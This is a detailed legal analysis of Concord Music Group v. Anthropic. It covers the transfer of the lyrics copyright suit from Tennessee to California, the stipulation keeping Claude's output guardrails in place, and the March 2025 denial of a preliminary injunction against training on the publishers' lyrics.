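# Concord v. Anthropic: the transfer to California, the guardrails stipulation and the denial of a preliminary injunction

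## The lawsuit and its transfer from Tennessee to California

In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a US copyright lawsuit, eight music publishers accuse Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot Claude, of copying their song lyrics to train Claude and of reproducing those lyrics in Claude's answers. They sued in federal court in Nashville, Tennessee, on 18 October 2023. The suit appears to be the music industry's first against a generative AI company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Suit Says Anthropic AI Model Copies Song Lyrics* (2023). A month later, the publishers asked for an order restraining Anthropic while the case ran. That request led to three decisions. The Tennessee court transferred the case to California in June 2024. In January 2025, the California court approved an agreement that kept in place Anthropic's guardrails, the measures Anthropic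 says it uses to try to stop Claude from giving out copyrighted text. In March 2025, the court refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics.

According to Concord Music Group's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), six of the eight publishers belong to Universal Music Publishing Group (Capitol CMG, Universal Music Corp., Songs of Universal, Universal Music – MGB NA, Polygram Publishing and Universal Music – Z Tunes). The other two, Concord and ABKCO, are independents. Concord is based in Nashville and has rights in more than 800,000 works. ABKCO is based in New York and holds rights in songs by Sam Cooke and by Mick Jagger and Keith Richards. The eight say they control millions of compositions together, but Exhibit A to their complaint lists only 500, which they called illustrative and non-exhaustive. They asked for up to $150,000 per infringed work, so damages for the listed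 songs alone could reach $75 million. In January 2026 the same publishers brought a second suit against Anthropic over more than 20,000 works (Fortune, 2026).

The complaint made four claims. The publishers alleged that Anthropic itself copied, distributed or displayed the lyrics (direct infringement), that it knowingly helped its users and business customers to infringe (contributory infringement), and that it profited from infringement it had the power to stop (vicarious infringement). They also alleged that it removed copyright management information, such as song titles and writers' names. A California judge dismissed all but the direct infringement claim in March 2025, then let the other three proceed after the publishers rewrote them.

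The claims concern both the copying of lyrics into the text from which a model learns (training use) and the text that Claude returns to users (outputs). The publishers described Anthropic scraping text from the internet, cleaning it, breaking it into tokens (words or parts of words) and fine-tuning the model on it, making further copies in the process. When asked for the words to Katy Perry's "Roar", Claude gave an almost identical copy. When asked only to write a song about "Born to Be Wild", it returned that song's lyrics nearly word for word, without crediting the writer. Because Anthropic had disclosed little about its sources, the publishers also used the outputs as evidence of the training, reasoning that Claude could hardly recite lyrics it had never processed. Anthropic defends the training as fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. On outputs,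 it points to its safeguards, as CMU reported in *Publishers hit back at Anthropic's claim* (2024).

On 16 November, in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023), the publishers asked the court to make Anthropic put effective guardrails on its current models so that they would not output the publishers' lyrics. They also asked it to forbid Anthropic from making or using unauthorised copies of those lyrics to train future models. Both requests covered the publishers' lyrics in general, with the 500 songs as representative works.

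A preliminary injunction is a court order that restrains a party while a lawsuit is undecided. To get one, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order (harm that a later award of money could not repair), that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Judge Eumi Lee in California denied the publishers' motion because she found no irreparable harm, and so did not consider the other requirements, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) noted. It took more than a year for any judge to rule on the motion because the publishers had sued in Tennessee.

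### Whether a Tennessee court had power over Anthropic

Tennessee was an obvious place for the music publishers to sue, since all of them have offices in Nashville and songwriters in the state are among their clients. Anthropic's first response, in November 2023, mostly challenged that choice. Its lawyers called the suit a "negotiating tactic disguised as a federal court complaint", as Law360 reported in *AI Music Copyright Defendant Says Tennessee Jurisdiction Strikes Wrong Beat* (2023). They asked the court to dismiss it for lack of personal jurisdiction (the court's power over a particular defendant) or transfer it to California, where many of the other copyright suits against AI companies were already pending. The publishers replied that Anthropic wanted to face claims only in "its Silicon Valley backyard".

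Seven months later, on 24 June 2024, Judge Waverly Crenshaw in Nashville agreed with Anthropic in *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC* (2024). Because he decided on the written filings alone, the publishers needed only a prima facie case, a burden that the Sixth Circuit (the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Tennessee's federal courts) describes as "relatively slight". He also had to view the filings in the light most favourable to them. He held that what they had alleged and shown was still not enough, so his decision did not depend on believing Anthropic's witnesses over theirs.

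The Constitution's due process clause limits state courts' jurisdiction over out-of-state defendants. Tennessee's statute extends jurisdiction to that limit, so Crenshaw had to decide only the constitutional question. The publishers relied on specific jurisdiction, which covers only claims connected with what the defendant did in the state. They did not argue for general jurisdiction, under which a court can hear any claim against a company.

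The Sixth Circuit uses a three-part test for specific jurisdiction from *Southern Machine Co. v. Mohasco Industries* (1968), and a plaintiff must satisfy all three parts. The defendant must have "purposefully availed" itself of the privilege of acting in the state or causing a consequence there. The plaintiff's claim must arise from the defendant's activities in the state. Finally, the defendant's acts, or their consequences, must have a substantial enough connection with the state to make jurisdiction reasonable.

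Copyright infringement is an intentional tort, so courts decide purposeful availment with the "effects test" from the Supreme Court's decision in *Calder v. Jones* (1984). The plaintiff must show that the defendant committed an intentional act, expressly aimed it at the state, and knew the resulting harm was likely to occur there. Both sides had confused this test with the looser standard for contract disputes, so Crenshaw read their arguments as if they had applied the effects test. He assumed, without deciding, that Anthropic had acted intentionally and had harmed Concord in Tennessee. Purposeful availment therefore depended on whether Anthropic had "expressly aimed" its conduct at the state.

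Under that framing, the publishers could not rely on their most natural argument, that a Nashville company feels its losses in Nashville. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff's injury in a state is not enough, and that the defendant's own conduct must connect the defendant to the state in a meaningful way. It was undisputed that Anthropic had developed Claude in California, kept the training computers and data in Virginia, and run the model from servers in Iowa.

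### The four contacts

The publishers offered four links between Anthropic and Tennessee, one of which was staff. Three of Anthropic's 261 employees lived in the state and worked from home: a recruiter, a research engineer, and an executive who was both Head of Product and Head of Business Operations. The publishers' strongest evidence concerned the executive, who had posted online that Anthropic was hiring, promoted Claude, and replied "Invite sent!" to a LinkedIn user asking for access to Claude's API (the interface through which businesses build Claude into their own software). The publishers argued that Anthropic was using such employees to attract staff and business in Tennessee.

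Crenshaw knew of no Supreme Court or Sixth Circuit decision on whether a fully remote employee brings an employer within a state's jurisdiction. He borrowed six factors from *Hall v. Rag-O-Rama* (2019), a Kentucky district court case:

- whether the employer sought the worker out in the state
- whether the worker mostly worked there
- how senior the worker was
- where the worker signed the contract
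- whether the employer knew of the remote work and facilitated it
- whether the work advanced the employer's interests in that state

Some of this favoured the publishers, since the three did work mainly from Tennessee and Anthropic knew it. But nobody alleged that Anthropic had recruited them to work there, required them to stay, visited them, or assigned them to build up business in the state. It had only let them work from home. The executive's posts never mentioned Tennessee, and the LinkedIn user could have been anywhere. Anthropic had also told the court that none of the three was responsible for training, developing, selling or marketing Claude, which is odd because they included a head of product and a research engineer. This seems to have mattered little, because Crenshaw accepted that the executive had posted in a senior capacity and still found nothing directed at Tennessee.

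The publishers also pointed to three Tennessee businesses that had licensed Claude. Their main authority was *Cole v. Mileti* (1998), in which the Sixth Circuit let an Ohio court hear a case against an out-of-state defendant who had negotiated a contract with an Ohio resident by telephone and letter. Crenshaw thought *Cole* did not fit because it was about breach of contract, the defendant had once lived in Ohio and had long done business with the plaintiff, and later courts had read the decision narrowly. He preferred *Calphalon v. Rowlette* (2000), where the Sixth Circuit held that a contract with someone in the state is insufficient by itself. Anthropic took applications from businesses anywhere in the United States, and nothing suggested that it had taken on these three because they were in Tennessee, so he considered their location "fortuitous".

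The website was a harder question, and the publishers had a precedent with seemingly similar facts. In *Neogen v. Neo Gen Screening* (2002), the Sixth Circuit reversed a trial court's dismissal and required a Pennsylvania company that tested infants' blood to answer a suit in Michigan. The company sent customers a password to read their results online, offered the test to parents "in any state", let Michigan residents print an order form to send in with payment, and published testing figures that included Michigan. The publishers argued that Anthropic likewise chose its account holders one at a time, because a Tennessee user had to supply a name, email address and phone number, enter a code that Anthropic sent, and accept its terms of service. They also argued that Anthropic had taught Claude to answer questions about where to go in Nashville and how to make the city's hot chicken.

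Crenshaw began with a sliding scale that courts use for websites, from passive pages that only offer information to sites on which a company plainly does business with visitors. He placed Anthropic's site somewhere in the middle, so he looked for signs that the company intended contact with Tennesseans in particular. *Neogen* helped the publishers less than it seemed to, because the Sixth Circuit had left open the "close question" of whether the website alone would be enough. That court relied mainly on the testing company's regular orders from Michigan customers and the business it could expect from the state every year. The publishers had no comparable evidence, and Crenshaw found nothing to show that Anthropic had made even one sale to a Tennessee customer through its site.

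This is probably the part of the opinion most open to argument. Crenshaw declined to call the site highly interactive partly because nobody had alleged that Tennessee residents could enter into contracts on it. Yet he also noted that every user had to accept Anthropic's terms of service, including a clause submitting to the exclusive jurisdiction of California's courts, and the publishers' complaint described a version of Claude that individuals could buy through the website for $20 a month. It would be surprising if no one in Tennessee had subscribed, but the publishers had to prove it, and a handful of subscribers might not have been enough. Crenshaw added in a footnote that courts in the Sixth Circuit have generally found isolated sales insufficient, without saying how many would be enough.

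The publishers' last argument concerned the lyrics themselves. They argued that Anthropic had reproduced, distributed and displayed their works to people in Tennessee, and they filed sets of Claude queries with declarations from Concord and Capitol CMG witnesses. This contact was the closest to the wrong they were suing over, because the alleged infringement reached a screen in the copyright owner's home state, while the other three contacts concerned Anthropic's business in general. Crenshaw dealt with it in one short paragraph. He called it "simply another way of saying" that people in Tennessee could use Claude, which he had already held was not enough. The brevity is a little unsatisfying, but the answer is consistent with the rest of his reasoning, since nobody had shown that Claude treated a request for "Roar" from Nashville any differently from one from Seattle.

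Because the publishers failed to show purposeful availment, they could not meet the *Mohasco* test, and Crenshaw did not address its other two parts. His reasoning suggests that a company does not target any particular state merely by offering the same chatbot on the same terms in every state, and that plaintiffs will often have to sue in the company's home state. A district court's opinion does not bind other courts, so other judges may disagree.

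### Transfer instead of dismissal

A court without jurisdiction over the defendant must either dismiss the case, leaving the plaintiff free to file again elsewhere, or transfer it to a court that has jurisdiction. Anthropic had argued at length for transfer and the publishers against it, but both sides addressed only 28 U.S.C. § 1404(a), the provision for moving a case to a more convenient court. Crenshaw could not use that provision because he had just held that he lacked personal jurisdiction over Anthropic, and under the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Pittock v. Otis Elevator* (1993), a judge cannot order a § 1404(a) transfer without it.

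Crenshaw considered two provisions that neither side had mentioned. Section 1406(a) applies to cases filed in the wrong venue, but he denied Anthropic's venue objection as moot without deciding whether Nashville was the wrong venue. Section 1631 applies when the court lacks jurisdiction, as he had found. It requires a transfer if the plaintiff could have originally filed the case in the other court and a transfer is in the interest of justice.

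The case met the first condition because the claims arose under federal copyright law and Anthropic had its principal place of business in San Francisco, so the Northern District of California could have heard it from the outset. On the second, Crenshaw relied on the injunction motion, which was fully briefed and which the publishers had presented as urgent. Neither side had said whether it would prefer transfer or dismissal if he found no jurisdiction, but he inferred that the publishers would prefer transfer. He therefore sent the case to the court Anthropic wanted instead of granting its first request, which was dismissal.

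### The cost in time

Crenshaw never ruled on the injunction. He could not restrain Anthropic without jurisdiction over it, so the motion waited while he decided that question. Anthropic (2024) filed its opposition on 16 January 2024, and the publishers replied in February. The publishers then asked for oral argument and later filed a motion asking about the status of their request, according to Justia's docket for *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2024). Trade groups supported both sides, including NetChoice for Anthropic and the Recording Industry Association of America for the publishers.

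After the transfer, the publishers had to file again. The later dates below, up to the oral argument, come from Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025).

| Date | Step | Days since first filing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2023 | The publishers file the motion in Nashville | 0 |
| 24 June 2024 | Crenshaw transfers the case without ruling on it | 221 |
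| 1 August 2024 | The publishers file a renewed motion in California | 259 |
| 21 August 2024 | The case passes from Judge Corley to Judge Lee | 279 |
| 25 November 2024 | Lee hears oral argument | 375 |
| 25 March 2025 | Lee denies what remains of the motion | 495 |

That is a little over 16 months, although preliminary injunctions are meant for emergencies. Crenshaw acknowledged that the transfer would add to the delay, but he held the publishers responsible. He quoted at length from *Ncontracts v. Holmberg* (2022), a case from his district in which the court had advised plaintiffs in a hurry to "play it safe" and file where jurisdiction is clear. He wrote that the publishers had made "a strategic decision to sue a California-based company" in Tennessee and had risked meeting "a jurisdictional hurdle too high to climb".

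He was right about the risk, but the detour through Tennessee explains only about half of the wait. The publishers renewed their motion 259 days after first filing it, and the ruling took another 236 days in California, where nobody disputed jurisdiction. If they had started in San Francisco and the case had moved at the same pace, they could have expected a ruling around July 2024.

The lost months may also have weakened their case. Lee thought money could repair any loss partly because the market for AI training licences had grown since the suit began, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*. A judge ruling in the summer of 2024 would have had less of that growth to cite.

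## The stipulation that kept the lyric guardrails in place

When Lee ruled in March 2025, only the half of the publishers' motion about training remained. The two sides had settled the other half, about Claude's outputs, in a stipulation (an agreement between the parties to a lawsuit), which became enforceable when Lee signed it. Training use was too important to both sides for a compromise, but Anthropic had claimed for a year that it wanted the same thing as the publishers on outputs.

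### Anthropic's account of its guardrails

When Anthropic opposed the injunction in Tennessee in January 2024, it told the court that it had always had guardrails against copyrighted outputs and that any failures were a "bug" and not a "feature". It listed limits on what the model could output, training to recognise and avoid infringing answers, and unspecified "other approaches". It also admitted that these measures were "not perfect" and that shorter texts might get past them, particularly when a user was trying to misuse Claude. Song lyrics are short texts, so the admission is consistent with the publishers' complaint.

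In a sworn statement of August 2024, *Declaration of Jared Kaplan in Support of Defendant's Opposition* (2024), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained how such failures happen. Anthropic tries to remove duplicates from its training text, but a model can memorise a passage that survives in many copies. Popular lyrics are likely candidates because they appear all over the web.

There is good evidence that some guardrails existed before the lawsuit. On 3 October 2023, two weeks before the publishers sued, a user apparently connected with them asked Claude for the words to "Chasing After You". Claude refused on copyright grounds and gave a short summary instead. The publishers' own expert filed a similar refusal for "I Will Survive". PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks AI copyright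 cases, reports that the publishers were still arguing in 2026 that Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued. These refusals appear to contradict that claim, although the "Roar" output shows that the early guardrails were unreliable.

Anthropic added more guardrails after the suit began. Kaplan testified that it had built filters to stop Claude from reciting the 500 listed songs, and that the publishers had not pointed to any infringing outputs since. In the public version of his statement, Anthropic redacted nearly all of the section on how the new guardrails work. A footnote left visible defines a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories instead of writing it). This suggests that Anthropic screens text with one, but the passage that would confirm it is redacted.

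Anthropic argued that all this made an injunction on outputs pointless. It said it had offered to work with the publishers on guardrails for everything they owned before they filed their motion. According to Anthropic, the publishers replied that their catalogue was "constantly being updated", then directed it to a public list of song titles without the lyrics.

The publishers' first motion had asked for "effective" guardrails. When they renewed it in California in August 2024, they asked only that Anthropic maintain its existing guardrails, while remarking that these "appear far from perfect", as Quinn Emanuel's client alert on *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) noted. Anthropic could hardly call this a burden after telling a court that the new measures would stay in place indefinitely. But the publishers also gave up asking a judge to decide how well the guardrails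 had to work.

Lee questioned both sides for four hours on 25 November 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Music Publishers Spar Over AI's Lyrical Intentions* (2024). She "strongly recommended" that they settle the guardrails request, according to *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"* on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. They did so five weeks later.

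### The terms

The lawyers signed the *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) on 30 December 2024, and Lee entered it on 2 January 2025. It is seven pages long, mostly captions, case history and signatures, and the obligations take up less than a page.

The parties defined the guardrails as measures that Anthropic "asserts" are meant to keep its models from answering with text that infringes the publishers' works or anyone else's. Under this wording, the publishers did not agree, and Anthropic did not promise, that the guardrails work.

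Anthropic's main obligation is to keep its existing guardrails on its current models and products. On new language models and products, it must apply guardrails to "text input and output" in a way consistent with the existing ones. "Input" here presumably means what users type, not the training text that lawyers in this case often call the input side. Anthropic may expand, improve or otherwise change the guardrails, as long as the changes do not "materially diminish" their efficacy. This flexibility makes sense because Anthropic releases new models every few months, and a duty to keep particular software running would soon be useless to both sides.

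The second term lets the publishers notify Anthropic in writing, at any time while the lawsuit is pending, that the guardrails are not effectively preventing outputs that contain their lyrics "in whole or in part" or create derivative works from their songs. Anthropic must respond "expeditiously" and investigate, and the publishers must cooperate in good faith. Anthropic must then give a detailed written answer that either explains when and how it will deal with the problem or clearly states that it will not. The publishers also keep the right to ask the court to step in quickly.

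Anthropic accepted the California court's jurisdiction over any dispute about the agreement, which rules out another fight over jurisdiction like the one in Tennessee. The court may enforce the agreement by "all lawful and appropriate means". The agreement does not list those means, but they presumably include holding a party in contempt, since Lee signed the agreement as an order.

In exchange, the publishers let Lee deny their guardrails request as moot. They formally lost that part of the motion, even though they got most of what they had asked for. Lee issued no injunction on outputs and made no finding about whether the outputs infringed copyright or caused harm.

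### A hypothetical failure

Suppose Anthropic releases a new model, and an employee of one of the publishers asks it for help learning a song on the guitar. The model returns the chords along with most of the lyrics.

The publisher sends Anthropic a written notice. The notice can concern any composition that the publishers own or control, including songs outside the 500 in the complaint. The publisher does not have to show that an ordinary customer received the lyrics. Anthropic then investigates and will probably want the exact prompt, the date and the account, which the publisher should have to supply under the duty to cooperate.

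Anthropic might find that its filter checks requests for lyrics but not for chords, and reply that it will extend the filter by a certain date. Or it might reply that the employee used an elaborate trick to get around the guardrails and that it will do nothing. Either reply would satisfy the notice procedure. The publishers could then go to Lee, and in an urgent case they could do so before Anthropic replied.

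The publishers might still lose, because Anthropic agreed to maintain its guardrails but did not guarantee that they would block all lyrics. One output containing lyrics would not by itself break the agreement. The publishers would probably have to show that the new model's guardrails were inconsistent with the old ones, or that some change had made them materially worse. A breach would be easier to prove if Anthropic had ignored the notice or released the model with no lyric guardrails.

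### What the agreement leaves out

Proving that the guardrails have become worse requires a baseline, but the agreement includes no technical description of them and no acceptable failure rate. If Anthropic replaced a filter, the two sides would have to work out how well the old one had performed in January 2025 before they could argue whether the new one was materially weaker. Anthropic holds most of the evidence on that question, and it did not agree to regular tests or reports.

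The timing is vague too. "Expeditiously" could mean days or weeks, and Anthropic has to provide its written answer only "ultimately". The publishers can use the notice procedure only while the lawsuit lasts. The duty to maintain the guardrails has no stated end date, although it would be odd for it to continue after the case ends, since it was meant to settle a request for temporary relief.

The agreement did not affect the dispute over using lyrics for training. Anthropic remained free to train new models on the publishers' lyrics, as long as it tried to stop those models from reproducing them.

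### Whether Anthropic conceded the output claims

The publishers presented the agreement as a concession by Anthropic. In January 2025, Universal said on their behalf that Anthropic was "effectively acknowledging the merits" of their output claims, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved 'guardrails' in Anthropic AI dispute*. In March, after Lee had denied the rest of the motion, the publishers went further and said that Anthropic "had already conceded the merits", Music Business Worldwide reported.

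The parties stated that nothing in the agreement, and nothing they said or did in connection with it, was an admission of "liability, fault, or wrongdoing by any party". Anthropic also conceded nothing in its public statement, which Slashdot's *Music Publishers Reach Deal With AI Giant Anthropic Over Copyrighted Song Lyrics* quoted from The Hollywood Reporter. The company said that Claude "isn't designed to be used for copyright infringement" and that the agreement was consistent with its existing priorities.

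The publishers can make the more modest point that, in January 2024, Anthropic did not defend the recital of whole lyrics as fair use. It argued that the request was moot and that it was not the direct infringer, because the people who typed the prompts had made the copies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later testified that models should not output copyrighted content because "it's against the law to do so". The publishers quote him in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). His testimony comes close to conceding that such outputs infringe copyright, but he gave it in a deposition, not in the stipulation, and it leaves open who is liable.

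The guardrails have been more useful to the publishers than the agreement about them. The publishers' amended complaint cited the guardrails as a sign that Anthropic knew Claude was giving out lyrics. They needed to show this knowledge for their claim that Anthropic contributed to its users' infringement. Anthropic replied that guardrails are not proof of infringement (Complete Music Update, *Guardrails aren't proof of infringement says Anthropic*, 2025). According to Loeb & Loeb, Lee let the claim go ahead in October 2025, reasoning that the guardrails alerted Anthropic to copyrighted material by allowing it to analyse prompts and outputs. She was deciding only whether the allegations were sufficient. Anthropic says the publishers dropped the claim in April 2026.

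By August the publishers were also citing the guardrails to support their direct infringement claim. They argued that because Anthropic can filter Claude's answers, it controls them and cannot blame users for them, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). If Lee accepts this argument, AI companies may worry that every safeguard they add will count against them in court.

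### The evidence on lyric outputs

On 25 March 2025, the day Lee denied the rest of the motion, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ordered Anthropic to give the publishers a "statistically significant sample" of user prompts and Claude's outputs from September 2023 to March 2024, Music Business Worldwide reported. The sample had to include conversations from before and after the suit began, and Anthropic had to keep each output with its prompt.

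Van Keulen also settled a dispute over how to search for song titles. The publishers wanted every conversation that contained both a title and the word "lyrics". Anthropic wanted only those in which the two appeared within five words of each other, and she set the limit at 20 words. Even the publishers' broader search would miss conversations in which a user asked for a new song and got an existing one, if the word "lyrics" never appeared.

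These records could be used to test Anthropic's January 2024 argument that the publishers had no evidence of anyone but themselves and their agents getting the lyrics out of Claude. They could also show whether the guardrails Anthropic added after the suit made a difference. The newest records predate the agreement by about nine months, so they cannot show whether Anthropic has kept it.

Concord Music Group and the other publishers asked for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) in March 2026. They said Anthropic's own records showed Claude giving users lyrics in response to requests for translations, chords, homework help and new songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026). In many cases, they said, the users had not asked for those lyrics. If so, Claude was giving lyrics to ordinary users as well as in the publishers' own tests,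 although the public accounts do not report how often. The publishers also said their investigators had obtained verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics to all 499 songs now in the suit.

Anthropic answered in April that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the outputs, and that it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). In 2024, Anthropic had made a stronger claim about how many of the outputs the agents prompted.

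The publishers also dispute that the outputs were a bug. They quote an internal Anthropic memo from August 2023, according to which models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT". They also point to a public Anthropic dataset in which human reviewers preferred accurate lyrics to inaccurate ones. Kaplan had already addressed the dataset in 2024. He said it came from a research project that predated the commercial product, that Anthropic had not told the workers to ask for lyrics, and that few did. The memo is weaker evidence than it appears, since a company can know that its model memorises text without wanting it to.

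The publishers told the court that the guardrails "have not prevented all outputs that reproduce Publishers' lyrics". They said Claude had reproduced lyrics from "American Girl", "Dog Days Are Over" and "White Christmas" after the suit began. The suit began more than 14 months before the agreement, and Music Business Worldwide does not date the examples more precisely, so they may predate the agreement. The examples show that the guardrails failed to block some lyrics at some point after October 2023, which Anthropic had more or less admitted, but not that Anthropic broke its promise.

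Lee may also narrow what the guardrails have to catch. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that at a hearing on 21 October 2026 she suggested AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. The agreement defines the guardrails by reference to infringing outputs, so the publishers would find it harder to demand a fix for any outputs she ruled lawful. Nine days later she complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of outputs were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

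The press coverage and PayAuthors' summaries of the 2026 motions mention no notice under the agreement and no request to enforce it. This is only weak evidence that the guardrails have worked, because the publishers would send a notice to Anthropic, not the court, and the public might never learn of one that the two sides resolved between themselves.

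## The ruling on the injunction's scope and on reputational harm

The stipulation left Lee with one request to decide. The publishers wanted her to stop Anthropic from using their lyrics "for future training of Anthropic's AI models" without a licence or other written permission, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*. She refused in a 13-page order on 25 March 2025. She first criticised the breadth of the proposed ban, then found that the publishers had not shown irreparable harm to their reputations or their licensing business. The reputation argument failed partly because of the stipulation the publishers had signed three months earlier.

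### Which models and which songs

Lee had been worried about the breadth of the request since the November 2024 hearing, when she spent the first 90 minutes on it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee holds marathon hearing re* (2024). One concern was whether the publishers were asking for a mandatory injunction, which makes a party do something, or a prohibitory one, which only preserves the existing situation. Judges are more reluctant to grant mandatory injunctions. Even a ban on future training could require Anthropic to act, since it would have to remove the lyrics from any text it had already assembled for its next model.

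The publishers narrowed their request as it applied to models. They told Lee that Anthropic would not have to retrain existing models or "pull models out of the marketplace", according to Farella Braun + Martel. Lee still warned that rebuilding the training text for models in development could impose "unforeseeable costs", according to TechTarget's *Anthropic's early lawsuit win pushes courts forward on fair use*. Her worry made sense because the ban the publishers first proposed covered "existing unauthorized copies", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal, Concord and ABKCO ask court for injunction*. Anthropic therefore could not simply have reused its old datasets.

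When Lee asked whether the ban would cover the 500 listed songs or everything the publishers own, they chose everything, including songs they might acquire later, according to Complete Music Update's *Music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic cut down by the judge* (2025). That could mean "hundreds of thousands" of songs, Music Business Worldwide reported, but the publishers' lawyer could not give Lee a number. The publishers proposed to update the list as they gained and lost rights. Lee called the later acquisitions an "unknowable universe of songs", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Music Publishers Say They're 'Very Confident' in Case Against Anthropic*.

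A party that violates an injunction can be held in contempt of court, so federal procedural rules require a judge to describe in reasonable detail what the order forbids. Lee found that the publishers had offered no "concrete or definitive way" for Anthropic to determine what the requested injunction covered or how to obey it.

TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reports that Anthropic argued it would be "virtually impossible" to obey the proposed injunction, because the publishers had not clearly defined the set of lyrics and lyrics appear all over the internet. Anthropic had told the Tennessee court that it does not seek out lyrics but picks them up while gathering web text in bulk. To comply, it would have had to recognise them wherever they occurred. The injunction would also have covered "portions of lyrics", which might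 include a chorus quoted on a fan's blog. A list of titles would help only a little, since many songs share a title and a page that quotes a song may not name it.

The publishers called their requested injunction "narrowly tailored" in 2023 and were still urging a narrow one in September 2024, according to Law360's *Parties To Music Publishers' AI Suit Brief Injunction, Motion To Dismiss* (2024). In the *Brief of the Recording Industry Association of America* (2024), the association and eight other groups supporting the publishers noted that Anthropic called its "mix" of training content proprietary. They argued that a company that selects its training content can stop training on particular works. That is a fair point, but choosing datasets is much easier than finding every copy of a lyric inside them. Lee wrote that the publishers "did not squarely respond" to her concern about managing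 the injunction, Complete Music Update reported.

She also had doubts about ownership. In a passage quoted by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, she said she did not have "unfettered discretion" to issue an order covering works "for which Publishers may not have established ownership or control". Anthropic had raised a similar objection in Tennessee, arguing that the publishers had accused it of infringing only the 500 listed songs and had not shown that any others were registered with the Copyright Office, which is normally necessary before suing. Later acquisitions would have made this worse, because if Concord bought a catalogue while Anthropic was training a model, the ban would expand to lyrics it had not covered when training began.

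Sookman treats the breadth of the request as one of two reasons for the denial. Lee was more tentative, writing that the undefined relief "casts a long shadow" over the request, according to MLex's *Anthropic defeats US preliminary injunction motion from music publishers* (2025), and that the injunction "may be overbroad". A judge can often fix an overbroad request by granting a narrower order, but redrafting could not have made up for the lack of irreparable harm.

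### A ban limited to the 500 songs

A ban covering only the 500 listed songs would have met most of Lee's objections about scope. Anthropic would have known which songs the ban covered, the publishers had claimed rights in each of them, and the list would not have grown. Anthropic had already built filters to stop Claude from reciting those songs, so it must have been able to recognise their lyrics. The parties would still have had to agree on how many words counted as a "portion". Michael Bennett of the University of Illinois Chicago told TechTarget that requests for injunctions against AI companies should be "as specific as possible".

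The publishers do not appear to have offered this narrower ban, perhaps because it would have left Anthropic free to train on nearly all of their catalogue. In Tennessee, Anthropic had said that lyrics were a "minuscule fraction" of its training data and the 500 songs a minuscule fraction of that. This suggests that excluding the songs would hardly have affected Claude, so the main burden of a narrow ban would have been finding the lyrics. A narrower request would still have failed for lack of irreparable harm.

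Like the proposed training ban, the stipulation covers the publishers' whole catalogue without listing the songs. It is workable because the publishers report specific failures and a missed song does not by itself put Anthropic in breach. Under the training ban, any of the publishers' lyrics in the training text could have been a violation, even if Anthropic did not know that one of them owned it. This comparison is an inference, as Lee is not reported to have made it.

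The stipulation's notice procedure would be hard to copy for training, because the publishers can test what Claude says but cannot see what Anthropic is about to train on. The parties could have reversed the order, with the publishers supplying their lyrics and proof of ownership before each training run and Anthropic making reasonable efforts to filter the lyrics out. In 2023 the publishers had given Anthropic only song titles. The Napster case, which RIAA cited in the publishers' favour, is a precedent for requiring notice first. A California judge granted record companies a preliminary injunction against the file-sharing service in 2000. On appeal in 2001, the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court whose rulings bind California's federal courts) found the injunction too broad and said the companies had to notify Napster of the infringing files before it had to block them.

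### The claim of reputational harm

Damage to a reputation can be irreparable because it is hard to price or undo. Lee accepted that losing control of a business reputation or customers' goodwill could be irreparable harm if there was evidence for it. The publishers argued that Anthropic deprived them of control over their works, denied them and their songwriters credit, and harmed their reputations by creating derivative works without permission.

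The publishers told Lee that Claude often combined lyrics in ways "inimical to authorial intent". Their most vivid example was Claude's mashup of "Candle in the Wind" and "Baby Got Back". Music Business Worldwide reported that Claude also added parts of "Goodbye Yellow Brick Road", which nobody had asked for. Elton John and Bernie Taupin might well have refused to license "Candle in the Wind", an elegy for Marilyn Monroe, for this purpose.

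Lee first answered that these were mostly complaints about outputs. A missing songwriter credit and an unwelcome mashup both occur when Claude answers a user, and the stipulation had already resolved the request about outputs. The publishers had gained guardrails but could no longer rely on their best evidence of reputational harm. They seem to have recognised this. According to Music Business Worldwide, their statement after the ruling said Lee had noted the stipulation as "an important part of its preliminary decision".

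The publishers could have connected the two halves of their motion by arguing that a training ban was the only reliable protection against bad outputs from future models. Anthropic had admitted that its guardrails were imperfect, and a model that was never trained on a lyric is very unlikely to reproduce it. But this argument would have been awkward to make just after the publishers had accepted the guardrails as a settlement.

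Lee also found the written declarations from the publishers' witnesses "largely duplicative of each other", Sookman reports. The witnesses called unlicensed use of lyrics "damaging" or "harmful" in general terms, but none explained how or why training Claude on the lyrics had been, or would be, "enormously damaging" to publishers or songwriters.

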